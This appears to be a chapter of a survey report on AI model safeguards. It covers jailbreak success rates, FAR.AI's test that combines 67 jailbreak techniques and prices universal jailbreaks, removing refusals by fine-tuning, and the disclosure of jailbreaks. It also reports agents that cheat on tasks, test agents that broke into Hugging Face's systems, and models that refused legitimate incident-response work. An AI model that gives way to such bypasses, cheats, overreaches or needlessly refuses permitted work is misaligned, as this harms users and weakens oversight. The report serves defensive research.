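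A recent comparison of open and closed models mostly concerns weak refusals. In September 2026, Scale AI, which red-teams models for AI developers, tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. A language model judged the answers and counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

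Mistakes in judging could not easily explain such a large gap on their own, but the 44% figure is for one model and may not be typical of open models. Each prompt was also a single message, whereas real attacks often take many steps.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why testing only direct requests isn't enough. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple bypass that they could reuse unchanged. On direct requests, it is as cautious as the best closed models in Scale's test, though the prompts were different. Its refusals offer almost no protection against an attacker who uses the bypass, which doesn't require modifying the weights.

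### The December indexes

Two organisations began publishing broader safety comparisons on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five tests and credits models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Without credit for harmless answers, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

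Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open models locally without any safety classifier. This is a reasonable way to imitate a motivated attacker, who has to use the developer's service for a closed model but would run an open one without a classifier. But the scores compare a complete system with a bare model, so a closed model may score higher because it was trained better or because it has a good classifier in front of it. A company that plans to run an open model behind a guard model should expect a different result from the index.

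Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes test results for individual models, including how well their safeguards prevent them from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan also holds contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In November's contest, with 24 models, the attack success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron series.

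Attacks on closed models sometimes succeed in these tests. In the biology test, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 tries at the first model or 11 at the second. Those tries run on the developer's servers, where a monitor may notice them, but an attacker can run an open model on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor them.

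Early news coverage presented the tracker as a defeat for open models. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open models fared worst as autonomous agents. That finding is about how agents behave while working for users, which is separate from whether a model helps attackers. Closed models also differ widely in how they behave as agents. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that in Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A developer's training choices seem to matter at least as much here as whether it publishes the weights.

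### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, its developer can try to limit the dangerous knowledge the model learns by filtering the pre-training data, the body of text from which it first learns. Fine-tuning can bring back answers that a model has learned to withhold, but whoever fine-tunes it has to teach it from scratch anything it never learned.

Filtering has the strongest evidence of any of these measures. AISI worked with Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, to train models on filtered data and then fine-tune them as an attacker would. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting this fine-tuning as defences added after training, and it did not significantly reduce general performance. AISI reports that Anthropic also found filtering reduced harmful abilities and preserved useful ones.

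OpenAI reused an existing filter for dangerous material on gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To see whether the cut made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way, after removing o4-mini's refusals. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, so the cut had no clear effect.

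These results are compatible. A model can learn a fact from the remaining half of the texts that mention it, so halving the texts on a subject is a much weaker measure than trying to remove them all. The comparison with o4-mini also can't isolate the effect of the data, because the two models differed in other ways. A developer who wants the benefit that AISI found probably has to filter thoroughly, and filters at that scale miss some dangerous texts and discard some useful ones.

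Even if a model's training data is thoroughly filtered, an attacker could use web browsing to give the model some of the knowledge it lacks. Browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement when OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology. Filtering should work best where the dangerous material is scarce and separate from ordinary science. It looks much less promising for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge and a model without it would be a poor programmer.

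### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to make fine-tuning itself fail. It resembles the adversarial training behind R2D2, except that the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L_{\text{harm}}\big(a(\theta)\big)\right] + L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

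Here a is one way of fine-tuning the model for harm, and a(θ) is the weights it produces. The first loss is high if the modified model gives dangerous help, and the second is high if the unmodified model does badly on ordinary tasks. The developer is looking for starting weights θ that yield a model of little use for harm even after harmful fine-tuning.

So far this hasn't worked well. AISI's review, written after the open-weight releases of summer 2025, reports that people can undo the current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. This is probably because, as with jailbreaks, the developer can simulate only some of the ways an attacker might train the model, and the attacker can choose another. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found such techniques either easy to get round or harmful to useful abilities, but consider it far too early to give up on them.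 *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, recommends that developers test how well refusals resist removal before any open release. Such a test would at least stop a developer from relying on a defence that fails within minutes.

### Staged release and full-access audits

A developer can also delay publishing the weights, since that step cannot be undone. In a staged release, it first offers the model as a service or to a limited group, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. An interval like this gives outsiders time to test the model while the developer can still change it. But it is useful only if the developer is willing to act on the results, and a few weeks may be too short for serious misuse to come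 to light. Özcan and colleagues go further and propose stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some high-stakes fields, releasing weights only to verified users.

In a full-access audit, the auditors can fine-tune the model as well as question it. AISI's researchers rank these audits and data filtering as the two most important measures for open models. They describe their ratings as best guesses, and AISI helped produce the main evidence for filtering. The malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is a good example of the method, but OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself, and its own advisory group judged the result. Outside auditors would be more credible, but few have training systems as good as OpenAI's, so they might underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

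An audit also becomes outdated. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and a fairly small amount of specialist data, and they list more elaborate set-ups that might have got more out of the model. Attackers can try those at any time after the release, so the developer has to leave a margin between the audited result and the level it considers unacceptable. gpt-oss was close to o3, which was only one step behind ChatGPT Agent, a model released in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to treat as High in biology.

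### Which of the four conditions fail

What happens to safeguards once weights are public depends on who runs the model. Many people use open models through hosting companies, because the largest models need hardware that few individuals own.

| Condition | Copy on a hosting company's servers | Copy on an attacker's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can reproduce the attack | Yes | Yes, if they learn of it |
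| The defence catches variants | Depends on the safeguard | Only if the defence is in the weights and survives fine-tuning |
| The fix reaches running systems | If the host installs it | No |
| The attacker must pass through the defended system | Only while using that host | No |

Attacks on open-weight models are easier to reproduce than attacks on closed ones because researchers can study the exact model that an attacker used, including modified copies on Hugging Face. But researchers struggle to find out about attacks that people carry out in private.

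The comparison with software fails most clearly when it comes to fixes. WannaCry's victims owned the unpatched machines it infected, and they would have wanted the patch. Someone who misuses a modified copy of gpt-oss controls the unpatched system and has no reason to install a fix, so better distribution, reminders or automatic updates can't solve the problem. Much of the appeal of data filtering is that it avoids this problem, because it needs neither a later fix nor a check that the attacker must pass.

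On hosted copies, both of these conditions can hold, and when they don't, it is often by choice. In May 2026 the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on the new one, for anyone with access to the service. DeepSeek could have trained the new model against that jailbreak or blocked it on its own servers. The Combating Terrorism Center wants legal obligations to extend to companies that host models. This would protect users of those services and make casual misuse harder, but an attacker with enough hardware could still run a copy elsewhere.

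## FAR.AI's test of four frontier models and the reporting of jailbreaks

Outsiders can check whether a company that runs its own model blocks known attacks. In July 2026 FAR.AI combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most from public sources, and ran the combinations against four closed models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and for Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

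### 67 techniques and 1,500 combinations

FAR.AI took the techniques from published papers, code repositories, forums and social media, and added a few of its own. Twenty-three of the 67 are ways of presenting the harmful request, for instance as part of a document that the model has to complete. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Seventeen transform the text, for example by encoding it, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

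The team rewrote most of the techniques because developers tend to block the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. The test therefore measures whether a defence catches variants, the second of the four conditions.

A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The team tried them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, drafted most of the requests, and three other open-weight models rated the more technical half, because closed models often refused to.

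Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each one on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, on the full 72. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a field. The table gives the number of jailbreaks that were universal in at least one field.

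| Model | Among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

In FAR.AI's technical report, $58 is the price of a Grok jailbreak that is universal in at least one field. The team found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the report doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the $58 attack on Grok worked in every field.

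### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 is the total spent on running the random combinations divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies that the whole random search on Grok cost about $3,700.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also model someone who tests one combination at a time, first on eight requests and then, if at least half succeed, on enough others to bring the total to 103. In simplified form, the expected cost is

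$$\text{cost} = c\,\left[\,8 + s\,(103 - 8)\,\right] \times \frac{1}{w} \times d$$

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the first check, and w is the share that pass both. The last factor, d, is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises if they are variations on one idea, because a model with ten versions of one weakness is harder to break than a model with ten unrelated weaknesses.

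Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of combinations pass the first check, 2% pass both, and d is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average, which costs 35 cents, and goes through about 50 combinations. Multiplying by d to correct for near-copies brings the total cost to about $26.

With FAR.AI's data, this method gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology. An attacker who skips the first check and tests every combination in full would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

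The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, but the ranking of the fields changed. For Grok, cyber was the cheapest field by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four vulnerable fields by the second method, at $206. The figures are therefore much more useful for comparing models than for deciding which field a company should fix first.

The $14,000 is a different kind of number. If a share p of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be

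$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that no more than three combinations in 1,000 work, and it used that rate to estimate the minimum cost of a search. That minimum, $14,200, is the same wherever the team found no working combination, including biology on Grok, even though the companies charge different prices. It mostly reflects the size of the test, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or how far above $14,200 the cost of breaking either model might be.

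All these prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They cover the fees for using the model, but not the attacker's time or the risk that the developer notices and closes the account. They are probably too high for someone with experience, since 77% of the red-teamer's combinations worked on Grok.

### A floor that skilled attackers can get past

Timm and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance. They left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target, including GCG, because such searches took too many resources to repeat across so many requests. Adaptive attacks of this kind defeated most of the defences in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. FAR.AI also held back some of its known attacks. A jailbreak had to work on 75% of requests to count, so one that worked on half of them would not appear in the results.

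Skilled people have done better than this toolkit. Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the GPT-5 period, that expert testers had broken every system they tried, although the time they needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. On 3 August, five days after FAR.AI's announcement, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and worked on the leaderboard.

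Compared with 600 human labels, the automatic judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than reported, so these errors don't undermine the main result. The human labelers checked whether answers were specific enough to act on, not whether they were correct, so some of the "successful" answers may have been useless.

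### Two companies used what was known

The leaderboard is good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI can build public knowledge of attacks into their defences. The team recombined known techniques in 1,500 ways, most of them new, and none reliably jailbroke either company's model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the models these two replaced in the test, did equally well. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The test can't show how much of this success came from public attacks and how much from private red-teaming, which both companies also pay for. FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release, so OpenAI may have had some practice against such attacks.

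Google and SpaceXAI had access to the same public attacks and to published descriptions of the defences. The biology results suggest that both companies could have used them more widely. The expert's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields the newer model had about as many as before or more. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its safeguards in biology, the field that worries people most, but not in the others.

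In the human check, the judge missed a third of the successful biology attacks, more than in any other field. If it missed the same share every time, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The zeros for Grok and Gemini may therefore understate their weakness in biology. But the same judge recorded ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so the improvement between the two versions is probably real.

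Davies reports that capability scores explain only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes improvements in resistance to engineering effort. Gleave was pessimistic about defences against jailbreaks until recently, but in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* he was relatively optimistic, largely because developers can now monitor a model's reasoning and internal activity as well as its text.

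FAR.AI has turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets dangerous help in the five fields. Alongside the standard, FAR.AI advises developers to monitor the model's reasoning and activations, filter prompts and answers separately, train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and test combinations of attacks instead of single ones. Developers could also use FAR.AI's method to generate millions of attack prompts as training data.

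Passing the test does not make a model secure, as FAR.AI says. A developer could pass by training on these 67 techniques while the model remains vulnerable to others, just as guard models can do well on public benchmarks and badly on new prompts. FAR.AI plans to revise the set, which would help if it does so faster than developers can tune their models to each version.

There is little evidence on newer models. The security company F5 (2026) also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its own ranking in August. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is third, just above GPT-5.4, so SpaceXAI may now block some of the known attacks. F5 sells AI security products and uses different tests from FAR.AI's, so this is only weak evidence. Google's position is also unclear. In Gray Swan's tests, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded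 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra, but these rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures.

### How software companies learn about flaws

FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted report before publication and gave the affected developers transcripts of the successful attacks. It could do this because it has contacts at these companies, which most people who discover a jailbreak lack.

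In software, an outsider who finds a flaw can report it through coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has run such a process since 1988. It takes the report, contacts every company whose product has the flaw and helps them agree on a fix. Meanwhile the finder holds off publishing, usually for a few months, but may tell other affected parties in private. CERT/CC then publishes an advisory. No single company can suppress the finding, and each has a strong reason to fix the flaw before it becomes public.

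Researchers and companies fought over these rules for years before settling on them. The rules are now under strain in software too, because many companies pay bug bounties (rewards for reported flaws) only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

### Few channels, strict NDAs and self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies have adopted bug bounties but not coordinated disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted to take part. Participants sign an NDA that forbids them from discussing their findings without permission, and Anthropic's NDA also covers jailbreaks it has already fixed. A participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore not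 be free to warn the other companies.

The companies also grade the reports themselves, against criteria that the researcher can't see. They have an interest in giving low grades, since a company that advertises that its safeguards passed outside tests doesn't want to announce a universal jailbreak.

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply.

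Google has defended its policy by saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a programme built around individual bug reports is unsuitable. It asks people to use the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but can't explain the method that produced it. Google doesn't promise to act on the feedback.

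Training a model to resist a whole family of attacks may take months, as Google says, but reports can still help in the meantime because the quick classifier updates in the rapid-response experiments depend on someone supplying examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed against combinations of techniques that other companies had already learned to block, so it is hard to blame these failures on an unsolved research problem.

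Some secrecy makes sense because, even after a company has retrained its classifier, some variants of a jailbreak may get through, and the same prompt may still work on another company's model. Publishing the full prompt after a fix is therefore riskier than publishing the details of a patched software bug. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let NDAs cover complete prompts and harmful answers, but they would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers straight away.

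Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that legal risk also gives developers a reason to ignore reports, though they offer no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the danger, and people who sue it later could use that record to show negligence. A legal duty to accept reports, or some protection for companies that act on them, would weaken the incentive to ignore reports.

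Anthropic's newest programme shows that a more open arrangement is possible. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. The programme followed unusual pressure from the US government, which had directed Anthropic to restrict access to the model over its cyber abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). No comparable programme exists for biological or chemical weapons, where the possible harm is at least as great.

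### A common scale for severity

Companies and governments also need to agree on how bad a given jailbreak is. Software has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. While restoring access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft equivalent called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it had been developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

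- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the score understates the danger, but they can't lower it. This makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing finding, though the company could still give low marks on the four questions.

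If the answer to the first question is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but one that does so now scores zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Scoring a jailbreak against the tools attackers can already get is sensible for a single decision, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak scores lower, even if it could do just as much harm. One company's poor safeguards might even lower the score of a jailbreak at another company, if assessors count the help attackers can already get from the less protected model.

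The draft is still a proposal and covers only cyber. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Forum's system resembles CVSS, and its ratings also depend on a jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. A shared scale would let outsiders compare companies, provided the companies publish their scores or let someone else do the grading.

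### FLARE-AI and sharing between developers

Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other US universities released FLARE-AI in July 2026, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. A researcher can file one report and let CERT/CC contact the companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as a first step towards the independent clearinghouse they want, which would also grade jailbreaks, pay rewards and publish how long each company takes to fix them. FLARE-AI is at an early stage and depends on companies choosing to respond, since CERT/CC can't make a company such as SpaceXAI read a report about Grok.

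The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks and defences. This could be the most useful of these efforts for building safeguards, because a jailbreak reported to one company could become training data for every member's classifiers within days, much as antivirus companies benefit from each other's samples on VirusTotal. The members have not disclosed how much they share, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to do so. Membership does not guarantee good defences, since Google DeepMind belongs to the forum and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did badly in FAR.AI's test.

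## Do defenders gain more than attackers from open models?

Published jailbreaks and open-weight models help people build safeguards, but they help attackers too. In July 2026, AI companies publicly argued about who gains more.

On 24 July a group of companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI soon signed too, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

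The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that when anyone can examine a model, more people can find its flaws and build safeguards for it. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Many signatories have a commercial interest because they sell open models or the chips that run them, but their argument still deserves an answer.

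A break-in that month gave them a good example. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, and its staff wanted a language model to help analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the first commercial models they tried blocked the requests, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no attacker data or credentials left the company.

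AI companies can't easily fix this by relaxing their safeguards. In other recent breaches, attackers tricked models into believing they were doing legitimate defensive work, according to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026).

The episode shows that open models can be very useful to people who defend computer networks, but not that defenders gain more than attackers, who can also download GLM-5.2. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to the letter on 27 July. He agreed with much of it but rejected two of its premises: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

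### Do defenders need the weights?

The best data on what researchers do with open weights comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and found 258 (242 without duplicates) that used a model in a way that required its weights. They also examined 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted the uses they found into eight kinds.

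| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Are weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a model to a task or subject | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination | Study a model's parameters and internal activity | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression | Make a model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% | Yes |
| Modification | Change a model in other ways, for example to edit its layers | 16% | Yes |
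| Continued pre-training | Expand a model's general knowledge with a large body of text | 8% | Yes |
| Combination | Merge models, or connect a text model to an image model | 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | Test how models run on different machines | 1% | Yes |
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the outputs | Not counted | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers include several uses. Researchers did almost nothing with closed models except prompt them. Miller and colleagues had to search specifically for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight.

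Developers of closed models sell some fine-tuning, but with tight limits. In June 2025 OpenAI's service accepted up to 512 megabytes of data by default, offered three training methods and let customers adjust a few settings. Customers could not see what changed inside the model. OpenAI had halved the data limit while the study was under way, which shows the risk of basing research on access that a company can change. When a company withdraws an old model, nobody can repeat experiments that used it.

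The study measures how researchers use models, not how much their work improves safety. A paper on teaching a model Spanish counts as much as one on defending it against jailbreaks. Some of the papers do cover defense. Researchers in Singapore, for example, found several layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical for safety and edited them to resist jailbreaks, which they could not have done without the weights. But the sample also includes a paper describing images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time. Because Miller and colleagues set out to find papers that needed weights, their 258 papers can't show what share of AI research would stop without access to weights.

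Some important safety research can be done with only a closed model. One team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to show that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples weakened its refusals, and that training it on more than 50,000 harmless examples could weaken them unintentionally.

The models in the study are also old and mostly small. No family came out after April 2024, and most models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Many of the safeguards described earlier started from models of similar size, including the first Llama Guard, WildGuard and circuit breakers. Researchers clearly need the weights of some good models, but it doesn't follow that they need the weights of the most dangerous ones. The main counterargument is that a defence that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so research on old models could become less relevant as the best models improve.

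### Controlled access and in-house research

A developer can keep its weights private and still give vetted researchers more access than ordinary customers have. On its own servers, it could offer them a version that refuses less, let them fine-tune the model freely or show them its activations. The developer can then record what they do and withdraw the access, which it can't do after publishing the weights. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a mild form of this, in which defenders get a new model before everyone else. It warns that blanket or permanent restrictions could concentrate power and leave society less resilient.

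Controlled access has two weaknesses. First, the developer decides who counts as a defender. Miller and colleagues note that companies could give researchers far more control than they do, but limit it to protect their intellectual property and revenue. Second, defenders have to share their data with the developer. With prior approval, Hugging Face's staff might have avoided the refusals, but they would still have had to send sensitive logs to another company in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to vet a model they can run themselves before they need it, SC Media reported.

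Closed developers have shown that a company can build strong safeguards without publishing its weights. Anthropic built Claude's protective probe and classifier in-house, and the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are closed. But closed developers did benefit indirectly from open models. For example, Anthropic adopted a rapid-response method that came from experiments that relied heavily on open-weight models.

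In-house safeguards protect only the customers of the company that owns them. A hospital that runs its own model can't install Anthropic's classifier, so it depends on open guard models and on the researchers who improve them. The case for open weights is strongest for these users. It is a good reason to publish many capable models, but a much weaker reason to publish one that could help a novice make a weapon.

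### Marginal risk

To compare the gains of attackers and defenders, one first has to decide what to count as an attacker's gain. An attacker who uses an open model might have done the same harm with a search engine, an older model or Metasploit. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow:

$$\Delta = a_1 p_1 h_1 - a_0 p_0 h_0$$

Here a is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The subscript 1 stands for a world with the release and 0 for one without it.

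Take an invented example in which criminals try to break into small businesses, and each success costs the victim $50,000.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 1,000 | 2% | $1,000,000 |
| Criminals also have the new model | 1,200 | 3% | $1,800,000 |
| Criminals and defenders both have it | 1,200 | 1.5% | $900,000 |

If only criminals use the new model, attacks cost businesses $1.8 million in total, of which $800,000 is the model's marginal risk. If defenders also use it and fix enough flaws to halve the criminals' success rate, total damage falls below its level before the release. Above the break-even success rate of about 1.67%, the release does more harm than good, however useful defenders find the model.

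The answer also depends on what else people can download. Suppose a rival's open model would already have led to 1,100 attempts with a 3% success rate, or $1,650,000 in damage. The new release then adds only $150,000. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to justify releasing gpt-oss, but many small increases in damage can add up to a large one.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, assessed open-weight models in 2024 by their marginal risk. The report's *Public Safety* chapter found that no model of the time helped people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. It considered the marginal risk in cybersecurity uncertain, partly because attackers could already get tools such as Metasploit for free. These judgments are now out of date. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating one of its models as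 capable of giving novices meaningful help with a biological threat.

Anthropic, a closed developer, has made the same argument in defense of its own model. When the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company objected that the capability behind the order was widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5. The Next Web pointed out that supporters of open weights made much the same case a month later.

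Marginal risk is harder to estimate for rare disasters. Suppose ten groups a year try to start a pandemic that would kill a million people, and a new model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths rises from 100 a year to 1,000. But the chance of ten years without a disaster would still be 99%, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the release had been safe.

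### What security's experience shows

For software, the evidence about who gains more from public attack tools is mostly historical examples. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding many flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to the systems they were testing. Organisations that work on defence also paid for much of their development.

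They admit that other transitions were rougher. In the early days of the internet, self-spreading malware gave attackers a large advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. They expect that AI could upset the balance again, with schools, hospitals and power grids most at risk.

The fuzzer example is persuasive about fuzzers, but published exploits are different. A company that runs a fuzzer on its own code may find a flaw before any attacker knows about it. A published exploit gives attackers something they can use immediately, while the defender still has to install a fix. WannaCry showed that even releasing a fix well before an attack doesn't protect people who are slow to install it.

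To measure the net effect of a published exploit, a researcher would need to know how many break-ins it caused and how many it prevented, but break-ins that never happened leave no record. Available proxies, such as counts of papers, are weak. About twice as many papers citing the EMBER malware dataset dealt with defence as with attacks, but one effective attack could outweigh many papers on defence.

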